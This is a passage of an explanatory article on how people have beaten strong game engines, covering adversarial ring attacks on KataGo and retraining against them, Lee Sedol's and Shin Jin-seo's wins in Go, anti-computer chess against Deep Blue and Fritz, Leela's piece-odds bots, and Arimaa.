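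The choice of network may still affect how vulnerable a Go program is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In tests on 24 games with ring patterns, the original adversary succeeded 70.44 percent of the time against the plain convolutional network and 23.91 percent against the mixed one. The improvement is large, but it may not extend to new attacks, which succeeded against the retrained KataGo even though it had beaten the original adversary every time.

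### Why each repair covers so little

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved. Adding training examples works for similar positions, but there are too many kinds of ring to cover.

Part of the difficulty comes from capturing races, in which each player tries to capture the other's group first. The outcome depends on how many liberties each group has, which of these they share, how big their eyes are and whether there is a ko. Sometimes three or four groups are involved. KataGo plays many ordinary races during self-play and learns most of the combinations. The same combinations arise when one of the groups is a ring, but KataGo has very few games of this kind to learn from.

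Wu gives another rule of thumb that fails on rings. To tell whether an eye is real, players look at the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false, because the stones around it aren't properly connected and the opponent can capture them separately. In a ring, those stones may be connected around the ring, so two eyes that look false can keep the whole group alive. Go players call this a two-headed dragon. It surprises people too, but they usually understand it once someone explains it.

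Tseng and colleagues turn this difference into a test. An engine fails if a person of ordinary skill, allowed to take over from it at well-chosen moments, would consistently do much better. All their defended engines fail. Against the ring attacks, an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring, which have few liberties and no way to get more. Against the gift attack, the amateur would keep the two stones.

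The researchers also suggest defences that don't depend on collecting more examples. An engine could train against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself, or it could keep learning while somebody is attacking it.

### What a person could still do

Pelrine also studied the new attacks and tried them against the December 2023 network. His results varied a lot with the type of attack.

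Pelrine won with the gift attack in March 2024, but only when KataGo used one visit, meaning it played the move its network rated highest without looking ahead. At that setting, KataGo is weaker than the best humans. Several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The players could set up the right shapes and keep the rest of the board stable, but KataGo never gave up the stones.

*Positional adversarial training* gives a likely reason. KataGo makes the gift only if it rates no other move much higher, and only if it doesn't search that area enough to find what follows. A person can't tell from the board whether either condition holds, and the margin for error shrinks as visits increase. Pelrine also had to limit KataGo's forcing moves elsewhere. If KataGo can play a threat that needs an answer, the position changes and superko no longer prevents it from recapturing.

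Pelrine made more than 20 attempts using the ring with the fixed inner shape before he won a game against KataGo at 512 visits in May 2024. In the earlier attempts, KataGo detected the danger in time. In the winning game, his move 277 threatened to cut off the ring's tail, a valuable capture in itself, and also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up the tail. It could still have saved the rest of the ring and kept a considerable lead by capturing some of the stones inside, but it played elsewhere at move 280, and Pelrine's next move decided the game.

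Pelrine beat the same network at 4,096 visits in July 2024, after only two failures. He tried to make the ring large and give the surrounding groups plenty of liberties. He also helped KataGo form an eye inside its ring, because this had seemed to help some earlier attacks. At move 232, KataGo could have forced a standoff in which neither group could capture the other, then used the time to take one of the surrounding groups. It missed this and lost the ring at move 253.

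Before the retraining, Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based bot. Afterwards, he won one game in more than 20 with one version of the ring attack and one in three with another. The samples are small and the conditions differed, but the retraining evidently made his task harder but not impossible. He chose the December 2023 network for the last game to compare the attacks, so that game doesn't show how he would have done against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues add that a human expert could also reproduce the attack on the transformer engine.

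Before each of these wins, a program had found a version of the attack that worked. Go players have themselves discovered ring positions that KataGo misjudges, as Wu's additions to the training show, but to win they also need a way to reach such a position in a real game against KataGo.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

KataGo has changed a good deal since these tests. Volunteers were still contributing about 133,000 games a week in mid-2026, according to its training site. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the series of larger networks that began in May 2024, because their modified software didn't support them. In April 2026, the site added a still larger network from outside contributors, which became the strongest on its list.

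Around August 2026, KataGo also gained networks based on transformers. According to *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, the new networks give stronger analysis at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. The notice contains no claim about rings, and the transformer engine that Tseng and colleagues built was vulnerable to them.

Two people who spoke publicly in August 2026 gave very different impressions of the current risk. One was Nate Morse, an American Go teacher and streamer, who told the game designer Frank Lantz in an interview that the ring attack would now fail against KataGo because its developers had trained it on the positions it misjudged. Morse called the most obvious attacks "sort of patched" but thought that many other weaknesses exist, most of them harder for a person to understand than rings. He also said the ring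 attack played no part when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, beat KataGo in a match that year.

Morse did not cite any tests. The measurements support him on the original version of the attack, since the old adversary stopped winning in 2023, but he may be too confident about ring attacks in general. Pelrine beat a network that had trained on rings for a year, and a program beat one that had trained on them for almost a year and a half. Neither Morse nor Pelrine's published games establish whether a person could beat the strongest networks of 2026 this way.

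The other was Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-submitted article on a Chinese news portal, reports his comments from a livestream. Ke said people can now more or less beat even the best engines by playing dumb. The human makes chaotic moves, the engine follows passively, and its position gradually weakens. He said this can work even when the engine gets nine handicap stones, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the weakness then.

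The article names only one engine, AlphaGo. Otherwise, it refers to top AI in general and gives no version, number of visits or game record. AlphaGo retired from competition after the 2017 match, so Ke is very unlikely to have been describing a recent test against it.

Ke's account closely resembles the research from 2022 and 2023. He said that people studying how to beat Go engines first used a very weak program against a strong one, then found that humans could do it too. Pelrine learned from such a program and then beat a KataGo-based bot after giving it nine handicap stones. Ke was probably retelling those results, perhaps with experience of his own, rather than reporting a new method against a retrained engine.

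If so, he and Morse were talking about different engines, and both could be largely right. KataGo networks from before December 2022, which the project still offers for download, have the original blind spot.

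## Go: the wins of Lee Sedol in 2016 and Shin Jin-seo in 2026

Two professionals have beaten top Go engines in public matches without capturing a ring of stones. Lee Sedol of South Korea won one of five games against DeepMind's AlphaGo in March 2016. Shin Jin-seo, also from South Korea and the world's top-ranked player, won two of three games against KataGo in July 2026, with two handicap stones. Both used what they had learned about the engine. But as far as anyone can tell, neither aimed for a kind of position he knew it would misjudge, whereas Pelrine tried from the first move to get a ring.

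### Lee Sedol's plan

Lee had won 18 international titles. The games had no handicap, and each player had two hours, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. AlphaGo won the match by winning the first three games, but the players still played all five.

Lee spent part of the early games looking for weaknesses. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a log of the match by DeepMind's chief executive, quotes professional commentators who said Lee played difficult moves to unsettle AlphaGo in game 1 and played safe in game 2. In game 3 he started a huge ko fight and lost it, then tried a few unusual moves near the end, apparently to learn more about how AlphaGo would respond.

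In game 4 Lee played in a style called *amashi*, in which a player takes secure territory early, lets the opponent build a large, loose framework of stones elsewhere, and then invades or shrinks it. The result depends heavily on whether the late invasion works. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Lee had been trying this since game 2 without success. Redmond, an American professional who commentated on the match, associated the style with a 19th-century Japanese master, so Lee had not invented it to play against computers.

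### Move 78

AlphaGo had a strong position for the first half of the game. At move 78, Lee played a wedge in the centre of the board, placing a stone between two of AlphaGo's. AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79. Engadget's *Google AI finally loses to Go world champion* (2016) reports Hassabis's statement that AlphaGo did not detect the error until move 87. us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI* reproduces a tweet in which he said that AlphaGo's evaluation network put its chance of winning at about 70 percent at move 79, and that the number "dived" at move 87.

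Eight moves, four of them AlphaGo's, therefore passed before the estimate fell. The fall gave AlphaGo more warning than KataGo usually got of a cyclic attack, but it came too late to save the game, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

According to Google's account of the match, move 78 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. The figure presumably comes from the network that supplied AlphaGo's move probabilities, which was first trained on human games. Uberdude (2016) pointed out in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, on the forum Life in 19x19, that AlphaGo's search would hardly have examined this move before Lee played it. An engine of this type can reuse the part of its search that follows the opponent's actual move, but here AlphaGo had almost nothing to reuse.

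The low probability can't be the whole explanation. Google gives the same 1 in 10,000 for move 37 of game 2, which AlphaGo played, so AlphaGo's search could choose moves that its network rated very unlikely. The wedge was also already on the board when AlphaGo chose move 79, so AlphaGo only had to evaluate the fight that followed, and it continued to evaluate that fight wrongly for several moves.

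The wedge was probably not a winning move. Redmond called it brilliant right after the game, but according to Garlock, careful review had convinced him by the next day that it didn't work. In apetresc's forum thread, Uberdude wrote that two commentators on the American Go Association's broadcast could not make the wedge succeed against correct replies, at least in the parts he had watched. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) analysed the game with KataGo, which still gave AlphaGo's side a comfortable lead after move 78. So AlphaGo's 70 percent estimate may have been reasonable when Lee played the wedge. AlphaGo lost the game with its reply, and its estimates were too high for the next few moves.

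### Whether Lee knew of a weakness

After the game, David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, said it was hard to say where an engine that improves through self-play would have "holes in its knowledge", but that a strong player might be able to push it into one. In the same statement, published by beSUCCESS, he added that weaknesses were hard to find through internal evaluations alone.

In *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* (Janjevic, 2016), Lee said that AlphaGo had more trouble when it played Black and that it responded badly to an unexpected move. Neither weakness is specific enough to plan a game around. AlphaGo had beaten him as Black in game 2 and had coped with his unusual moves in game 3. A player who wants to surprise an engine still has to find an unexpected move that damages its position.

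Lee also had little opportunity to find a weakness in advance. The public could not download AlphaGo, so he couldn't test positions against it at home, as later players could with KataGo. Even members of the DeepMind team, who had the program, were still trying to understand AlphaGo's mistake the next morning. Most likely, Lee's general plan led to a complicated fight in the centre, he found a move there during the game that AlphaGo's search had mostly ignored, and AlphaGo answered it badly.

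AlphaGo's error may still have been a blind spot. The program might have misjudged a whole class of similar fights, and a player with a copy of it might have learned to bring them about. One game can't settle this, and Lee had only one more game against AlphaGo.

### Game 5 and AlphaGo's later record

Lee asked to play Black in game 5 because he had already won with White and thought a win with Black would be worth more. This gave AlphaGo White, so Lee gave up one of the two advantages he had just named. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo in 2015, confirms in his commentary *Game 5* that AlphaGo did better with White. He had access to the program's estimates when he wrote the commentary.

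Lee again started by taking territory, and he played the first 16 moves so quickly that he seemed to have prepared them. At move 58 AlphaGo made an exchange that allowed Lee to kill one of its groups. Fan checked the data on this apparent blunder and found that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances had barely changed and that the program was not misjudging the position as it had in game 4. The dead stones still affected the fighting nearby. AlphaGo's next move, at 60, would have failed earlier in the game, but changes on the left side had removed Lee's refutation. AlphaGo's estimate rose from 56 percent at move 26 to above 70 percent by move 68.

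Lee then invaded AlphaGo's framework with move 69. AlphaGo attacked the invading stones, and at move 79 Lee turned back to make an eye instead of pushing out into the centre. Fan thinks Lee would have pushed out perhaps nine times out of ten, and suspects that the capture on the left had made him feel safely ahead. According to AlphaGo's analysis, pushing out would have left the result open. After Lee turned back, AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning reached 76 percent at move 80 and 92 percent at move 144, and Lee resigned at move 280.

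Lee's plan had again produced early territory and a late invasion, but it gave him no way to make AlphaGo misjudge the fight. He still thought AlphaGo was beatable, saying it was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*).

Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a newer version, AlphaGo Master, in May 2017. He lost the first game by half a point, but it was less close than that sounds. AlphaGo chose moves for their probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would give up points to make a small win safer. Morse said in his interview with Lantz that he didn't think Ke could possibly have won a game. Lee's win was little help to Ke, because it showed one mistake by an older version and Ke had no copy of the new one to search for others.

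AlphaGo beat Fan 5–0 and Lee 4–1, according to Google DeepMind's summary of its matches. Including the games against Ke, it won 12 formal match games against the three and lost one.

### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

Shin had a much better opportunity to prepare, since he could run KataGo himself. The Korea Times reports that he spent months studying it.

Shin had two handicap stones, and KataGo got only half a point for playing White instead of the usual 7.5. Together these gave Shin a starting lead of about 18 points. Son, a Korean journalist who covered the match, reports that Shin said humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" but that he would have had the advantage with three stones.

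Other conditions also helped him. Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. KataGo could still search a reported 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. If those variations are visits, that is about 200 times the estimated number at which an older KataGo network overtook the best humans.

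The organisers also left KataGo's handicap mode off. Morse explained to Lantz that KataGo's training includes games between a copy with a lot of search and a copy with less. From these games, KataGo learns a second way of playing for when it is the stronger side, with aggressive moves that an equal opponent would refute but a weaker one probably won't. With the mode off, KataGo plays as if its opponent were equally strong, which makes it less dangerous when it is 18 points behind and needs the human to make mistakes.

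| Game | Result | Moves | Points Shin lost from a lead of 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 17 July | Shin resigned, 28.8 points behind | 245 | about 47 |
| 2, 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 | 14 |
| 3, 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | 7 |

### The surprise in game 1

Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead to the end. According to Yangcheng Evening News, the usual reasoning for this approach is that when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent has to assume it has already worked out the continuation, which affects his nerves and his choice of moves.

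KataGo's second move approached one of Shin's corner stones from three spaces away, which players rarely do. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but he told reporters that it made a month of preparation useless.

According to Morse, Shin also wrongly took the strange move as a sign that KataGo would be playing to exploit him rather than choosing the best moves. Morse himself at first thought handicap mode must be on, and he still finds it hard to explain how KataGo came to play such a move without it. Shin responded by playing too defensively, then felt he had to make up for this by attacking. At move 103 he tried to split KataGo's stones in the centre from those on the lower side, and the estimate shown to viewers turned against him for the first time. KataGo went on to capture five of his stones in the lower right. When Shin resigned, he had almost two of his five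 hours left.

Knowing how an engine usually plays can thus hurt a player if the engine plays differently. Pelrine faced less of this risk because he relied on a mistake that KataGo's network made regularly, largely regardless of how it played the opening.

### A memorised opening in game 2

In game 2 KataGo invaded Shin's lower-right corner early on. Shin answered with a joseki, a sequence that players have worked out in advance as good for both sides. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* describes how he passed up a simpler line for a long, complex one. After about five minutes the players had made 53 moves and settled roughly a quarter of the board. Korea JoongAng Daily credits KataGo with starting the sequence, while the other reports stress Shin's choice of variation, and these accounts are compatible because he made that choice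 after KataGo invaded.

One wrong move in a joseki of this length can ruin the position, and professionals still make mistakes in this one against each other. But Shin had learned the correct replies, largely from KataGo's own analysis, and played them without error.

Morse describes KataGo as having expected the fight to be very hard for Shin. This description is loose, because KataGo was not adjusting its play to a human opponent. But KataGo works out each position afresh, and its calculations don't account for the possibility that the other player has memorised the answers. KataGo often does well by breaking off a joseki partway and playing elsewhere. Morse says this joseki is one of the few in which a player should answer most of the moves, so breaking off would have hurt its position.

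The sequence helped because engines usually catch up gradually. Morse says KataGo gains mostly through human moves that each lose a fraction of a point, too little for anyone to call them mistakes. In a game of 290 moves, Shin makes about 145 of them, so a lead of 18.5 points allows him to lose an average of about 0.13 points per move. If he plays 26 of those moves from memory without losing any points, he can lose about 0.16 points on each of the rest. He also removes a large open area where he could have lost far more in a fight.

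A fight in the centre also helped decide the game. Shin could have connected his stones and waited, but at move 102 he cut a large white group in two. On the broadcast, his estimated chance of winning dropped to 89 percent at one point, and he said afterwards that he had briefly thought he might lose. He had checked the clock before deciding, and said he would not have made the cut if he had been short of time. KataGo had 20 seconds for each reply. Morse thinks that with handicap mode on, KataGo would have made the fight harder and could have won.

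### Giving up points in game 3

Shin's lead shrank by only about 7 points in game 3, and Morse believes he gave up many of those on purpose. Shin repeatedly accepted a slightly worse result in one area to get a simpler position. He concentrated on territory, avoided complex fights, and turned a framework towards the centre into secure points. KataGo opened with a different corner move this time, but Shin's estimated chance of winning never fell below 95 percent.

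Suppose a player who is 15 points ahead can choose between two moves. One keeps the 15 points but leaves two groups unsettled. The other gives up 2 points and makes both groups safe. An engine playing against its equal might choose the first, because it can handle the complications. A human may do better with the second if he would lose more than 2 points on average in those complications. Shin still had to be careful, because he would also lose some points unintentionally, and both kinds of loss reduced his lead.

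Morse's comparison of the two players suggests why this worked. He thinks Shin was better than KataGo at reading in this match, meaning that he calculated sequences of moves more accurately, but that KataGo was far better at judging the resulting positions. Shin might read out two lines correctly, one leaving him ahead by 7 points and the other by 9, and have no reliable way to tell which was which. A simpler board leaves fewer such judgements to make. Morse's claim about reading is only one strong player's impression, but the strategy makes sense even if KataGo was also the better reader.

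Shin saw a weakness in KataGo's style. "Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks," he told reporters after the match. This is probably due as much to the settings as to KataGo itself, since its handicap mode is meant to make it take more risks against weaker opponents.

None of this depended on KataGo misjudging a particular kind of position. A player who is ahead against a stronger human would also settle the board and avoid fights. Morse ruled out the cyclic attack as a factor, and thinks Shin could have tried it but that it would have been "lame".

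### The usual result with two stones

Professionals regularly play casual games against the engine FineArt on the Chinese server Fox, with the same handicap and one minute per move. Morse estimates that FineArt wins about 90 percent of these games, perhaps a little less against the very best players. When a professional wins, the margin is usually half a point or one and a half points. Morse doubts that anyone has beaten FineArt by as much as 11.5 points.

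The broadcasts gave Shin a 99 percent chance of winning at the start of each game, although professionals with the same lead lose most of their games against FineArt. The percentage describes roughly what would happen if an engine took over both sides, so it is a poor guide to how likely a human is to hold on to the lead.

If Shin had a 10 percent chance of winning each game, he would win at least two out of three about 3 percent of the time. So his chances were probably better than those of professionals on Fox, but we can't tell from the match how much his strategy contributed. He was also the best human player, he had five hours per game instead of a minute per move, and he was facing a different engine with its handicap mode off. Before the match, he said he had never beaten an engine of similar strength in practice, even with two stones. Afterwards, he told reporters that he couldn't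 say with confidence that he would "consistently beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap".

The sponsors intend to hold a similar match every year. Morse expects they may keep the two stones next time but turn on handicap mode and let KataGo calculate during the human's turns.

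## Chess and Arimaa: slow plans against programs with limited foresight

Shin protected his lead over KataGo by settling the board and avoiding fights. Chess players had used quiet play against engines since the 1980s, but they had no lead to protect. They wanted positions where calculation helped less because a plan would take effect only beyond the moves the engine had searched. This worked for a while against the best programs, though seldom for a whole match. Chess engines are now so strong that even grandmasters often lose to an engine that starts without a knight.

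### Playing beyond the search

Anti-computer play exploits the general weaknesses of engines, above all the horizon effect. Suppose an engine searches ten half-moves ahead and a plan wins a pawn after sixteen. The engine can't detect the loss during the first six half-moves, and it may play moves that make its defence harder. A trap that works within four half-moves is useless because it falls entirely within the engine's search.

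Engines play their first moves from an opening book, a stored collection of prepared moves. A player can make the book useless with an odd early move, but he gives up his own preparation too. This tactic gained human players little in tournaments against computers.

Closing the centre was a better idea. Pawns only move forwards and can't capture straight ahead, so two opposing pawns that meet on a file block each other. When several pairs lock in the middle of the board, the pieces behind them can't attack each other quickly. Both sides may need ten or twenty moves to prepare a pawn advance that opens the position. A strong human knows which advance to aim for, while an engine with a hand-written evaluation may give dozens of aimless moves about the same score.

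Players also avoided exchanges, because an engine can search further when there are fewer moves to consider. If each position has b legal moves, an alpha-beta search that examines the best moves first has to look at roughly this many positions to see d half-moves ahead:

$$N \approx b^{d/2}$$

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. That would cover about 14 half-moves if each position had 30 legal moves, and about 21 if each had 10. These figures are rough because real engines search some lines much more deeply than others, but they explain why a crowded board suited the human.

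The advice had exceptions. Exchanging queens let the engine search further, but it could still help the human because it removed the piece that makes the most tactical threats.

### Kasparov against Deep Blue, 1997

Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. In the last game, he slowly improved his position while Deep Blue did very little. By move 43, its pieces were stuck in a corner and it could do little but move its king back and forth.

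Kasparov had fewer known weaknesses to exploit in the May 1997 rematch. IBM's team could change the program between games, and he did not have access to its recent games. He knew of no particular mistake that he could expect Deep Blue to repeat, so he had to prepare for engines in general.

Kasparov chose quiet openings in his three games with White, winning game 1 and drawing games 3 and 5. In game 3, his first move was to advance his queen's pawn one square, a rare choice intended to take Deep Blue out of its opening book. With Black, he lost two games and drew one, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

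In Game 2, Kasparov played a closed opening, expecting Deep Blue to have trouble finding a plan. At move 36, Deep Blue could have used its queen to win two pawns, but Kasparov would then have advanced his e-pawn and become active. Instead, Deep Blue opened a file at the edge of the board and put a bishop on e4, blocking that pawn. Kasparov found this so unlike a machine that he suspected human help, which IBM denied. He resigned at move 45, although later analysis indicated that he could have drawn by repeatedly checking Deep Blue's king.

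One position in game 6 decided the match. Kasparov chose the Caro–Kann, a solid defence that he didn't usually play, and on his seventh move he attacked a white knight with his h-pawn. A well-known reply gives up the knight for a pawn and stops Black's king from reaching safety. Kasparov thought an engine wouldn't sacrifice a piece without a concrete gain in sight. Deep Blue played the sacrifice, and Kasparov resigned after White's 19th move. He had assumed that the engine would have to find the move by search, but an opening book can contain sacrifices that the engine's search would reject.

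Kasparov's natural style was active and aggressive. He later wrote, "While I was playing anti-computer chess I was also playing anti-Kasparov chess."

Kasparov's quiet approach gave him an advantage in games 3, 4 and 5, but he won none of them. He may have missed a win in game 4 because he was short of time, and analysts later found a win that he had missed at move 44 of game 5. He still had to calculate accurately to turn a good position into a win, often when there were few enough pieces left for Deep Blue to search further ahead.

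### Kramnik against Deep Fritz, 2002

Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's world title in 2000, had much better conditions for his match in Bahrain. The makers of Deep Fritz froze its code beforehand and gave him a copy to practise with for several months. If a game went past move 56, he could adjourn it overnight and analyse the position with his copy.

After a draw in game 1, Kramnik won games 2 and 3 by building long-term advantages that Fritz did not recognise in time. He was also willing to trade pieces. In one of the draws, he used the Berlin Defence, whose main line exchanges queens on move 8.

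A draw in game 4 left him 3–1 ahead, but he lost the next two games.

Kramnik lost game 5 through a blunder. Early in the middlegame of game 6, he stood better and could have continued quietly, but he sacrificed a piece to attack the king. Engines defend best against such attacks, because the threats are immediate and the search can examine every one. Fritz found a watertight defence, and Kramnik resigned. Later analysis suggested that Fritz probably couldn't have forced a win from the final position, so Kramnik had given up a likely draw by resigning.

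The last two games were draws, and the match ended 4–4. By playing quietly, Kramnik had twice beaten a program he knew well, but he still made blunders, and he had to keep resisting attractive alternatives for eight games.

### Kasparov against X3D Fritz, 2003

In November 2003, Kasparov played four games against another version of Fritz. Game 3 is the clearest example of a closed position defeating an engine. This is the board after 12 moves each, with White's pieces in capitals, Black's in small letters and N for knight:

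```
8  r  .  b  q  k  .  .  r
7  .  p  .  n  b  p  p  p
6  .  P  p  .  .  n  .  .
5  p  .  P  p  .  .  .  .
4  Q  .  .  P  p  .  .  .
3  B  .  N  .  P  .  .  .
2  P  .  .  N  .  P  P  P
1  R  .  .  .  K  B  .  R
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

Four pairs of pawns block each other on the b-, c-, d- and e-files. White has more room on the left, and no black pawn can defend Black's pawn on a5. Kasparov attacked that pawn with a knight and took it on move 16. He then brought up his pieces and advanced his a-pawn, which reached a6 on move 29 and broke open the wall of pawns. That was 26 half-moves after he won the a5 pawn, far more than the 14 that Deep Blue could look ahead in a crowded position, by a rough estimate.

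Black's natural plan was to advance the f-pawn and attack on the right, but Fritz never moved that pawn. Its bishop went from e7 to d6 and straight back, and its king later went to h8, back to g8 and to h8 again. Its operators resigned after Kasparov's 45th move, with another white pawn about to break through.

Kasparov only tied the match, 2–2. He had lost game 2 after blundering on move 32 while short of time, and the other two games were draws.

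### Nakamura against Rybka, 2008

In 2008, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat the engine Rybka in an online game in which each player had three minutes. The key position was completely locked, and neither side could make progress without giving something up.

A chess player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. An engine that evaluates its position as winning will try to avoid this. Suppose its evaluation is three pawns in its favor. Giving up a pawn to restart the count leaves it with a score of +2, which is better than 0 for a draw, so it gives up the pawn. This can lose the game if the wall of pawns was the only thing holding back the opponent's pieces. Rybka lost after opening the position to avoid the draw.

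Nakamura's patience exploited the engine's reliance on counting material, which was a poor guide in a position where the extra material had no use. One fast game can't show how often the method worked.

### Why slow plans stopped working

David Levy, an international master known for quiet play against computers, beat the reigning computer champion, Cray Blitz, 4–0 in 1984. Five years later, he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor. Results also shifted toward the programs at the annual Aegon tournaments in The Hague, where equal numbers of people and programs played each other. Humans took 58 percent of the points in 1992, half in 1994 and 46 percent in 1996, although stronger human players had begun to enter.

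Kramnik tried again in 2006 against a newer Deep Fritz. He steered the first five games into slow positional play, but he drew four and lost game 2 by overlooking a checkmate in one move. Needing a win in the last game, he chose a sharper opening and lost, so Fritz won the match 4–2. The last known human win against a leading engine under normal tournament conditions was Ruslan Ponomariov's against Fritz in November 2005.

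Faster hardware explains only part of the change. By the formula above, a machine a thousand times faster gains about four half-moves when each position has 30 legal moves. Those extra half-moves would not have revealed Kasparov's plan in 2003. Engines also became better at choosing which lines to examine and at evaluating the positions they reached. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament with nine wins and a draw. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

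Neural networks went further because they learn to predict the result of the game, however distant. A network trained on many locked positions won by the side with more room can rate that side higher long before its search finds the breakthrough. Early networks had the opposite weakness to older engines, because their selective search could miss a short tactical trap.

People won few games even against that weakness. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that the grandmaster won one and drew six of his 44 games against an early version of Leela, a free engine modelled on AlphaZero. Leela lost that one game through a blunder it would probably have avoided with a quarter of a second's thought.

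Human players can still save a draw by locking the position. In a more recent fast game, Nakamura lost a rook for a pawn but blocked the board, and the engine, which had no record of the earlier moves, let him draw by repeating the position.

### Engines that start without a piece

Since 2023, people have been able to play Leela on the website Lichess at material odds, where the engine starts without one or more pieces. An ordinary engine handles this badly because it assumes perfect replies. Almost every move is therefore rated as losing, and the engine doesn't favor the one that a human would find hardest to answer. One player with a Lichess rating of about 2100 beat Stockfish at rook odds on the first attempt but lost game after game to Leela.

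The developers first used a setting called contempt, which makes Leela evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker. Chess ratings translate a difference of D points into an expected score, counting a draw as half a point:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

One configuration in Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* sets contempt to 450. A player with a 450-point rating advantage would expect to score 93 percent from an equal start. The setting makes the engine keep complications that it would avoid against an equal opponent. But Kaufman (2023) pointed out in *LeelaKnightOdds* that with so much contempt, Leela can't be expected to hold its own against Stockfish from a balanced position.

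Contempt did not fix the network's own errors. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), ordinary networks played worse as more pieces were missing, especially bishops. They seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still there, and they neglected the pawn weaknesses caused by the bishops' absence. This resembles KataGo's trouble with rings, since normal training games rarely contain either kind of position.

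Volunteers therefore trained networks for particular odds. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes these networks as much stronger than an engine using contempt alone. The queen-odds network was reportedly trained against a model of strong human players. Like the adversary that beat KataGo, it could learn which mistakes its target was likely to make.

A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explains that, without contempt, the network played worse with more than about 1,000 search passes, because it found the refutations of its best ideas. A human might never have found those refutations.

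*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes the resulting style. Leela avoids exchanges even when it has to retreat a piece to a worse square, and it chooses pawn structures that few people have studied. The article compares this to leaving the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors.

### How often people win

In March 2025, Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the bots, estimated the Lichess blitz rating a person would need to score 50% against them in games with five minutes per side plus three seconds per move.

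| Leela's missing piece | Leela's colour | Rating needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | Black | 2400 |
| Queen | White | 2550 |
| Rook | Black | 3000 |
| Rook | White | 3050 |
| Knight | Not stated | 3200 |

Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in the world, was rated 3131 there at the time. By the formula above, a player 200 points below the required rating would score about 24 percent.

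Match results support this. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports 18 knight-odds games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus ten seconds per move. Leela won 14, drew two and lost two. lkaufman's *Update on "LeelaKnightOdds"*, written before the specialised networks, reports that Leela beat an anonymous grandmaster 13–2 and that a player rated 2008 had lost 110 games in a row.

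In 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project offered a prize for beating a bot that started without its queen while the human started without a knight. *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) puts the bot's performance at about 2860 on the Lichess blitz scale in games with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only the winner, Xiong, scored at least even, and some others failed despite higher ratings than the bot's. The bot performed more than 100 points better at faster speeds. The extra time in the slower games probably helped the humans, but most of them had also gained experience in the faster games first.

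These figures don't come from a random sample of players. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that the Lichess statistics favour Leela, and one user with more than a thousand games distorts the results for a rating band.

### What people try against the odds bots

Players who start with extra material usually want exchanges, which is the reverse of the old advice. By the standard piece values, a full set is worth 39 points, so a player who is a knight ahead leads 39 to 36. If equal exchanges reduce the totals to 8 and 5, the same three-point lead matters much more. Some players play clearly inferior moves, or even let their queen be trapped, to simplify the game.

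Preparation also helps. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, Blass calls the queen-odds bot too easy to prepare against. In one game, he took his first seven moves from earlier games against it. Another player used trial and error to find sharp old gambits that opened the board quickly and gave him a decisive advantage. Xiong said that his many one-minute games against the full queen-odds bots had helped him.

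Draws are easier to get than wins. According to Leela Chess Zero, the bot will usually repeat moves if it is still far behind, since a draw is better than the loss it predicts. Draws did not help players who needed wins for the prize.

### Arimaa

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed Arimaa after Kasparov's defeat in 1997 and published the rules in 2002. He wanted a game that people could play with a chess set but that would be difficult for engines. Each player has 16 pieces, from one elephant down to eight rabbits, and wins by getting a rabbit to the far side. Stronger pieces can push, pull or immobilise weaker ones.

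In Arimaa, a turn has up to four steps, which a player can split among several pieces. If 20 steps were available at each stage, there would be 160,000 sequences of four, though many would lead to the same position. Each player also chooses one of 64,864,800 starting arrangements, so a conventional opening book helps little.

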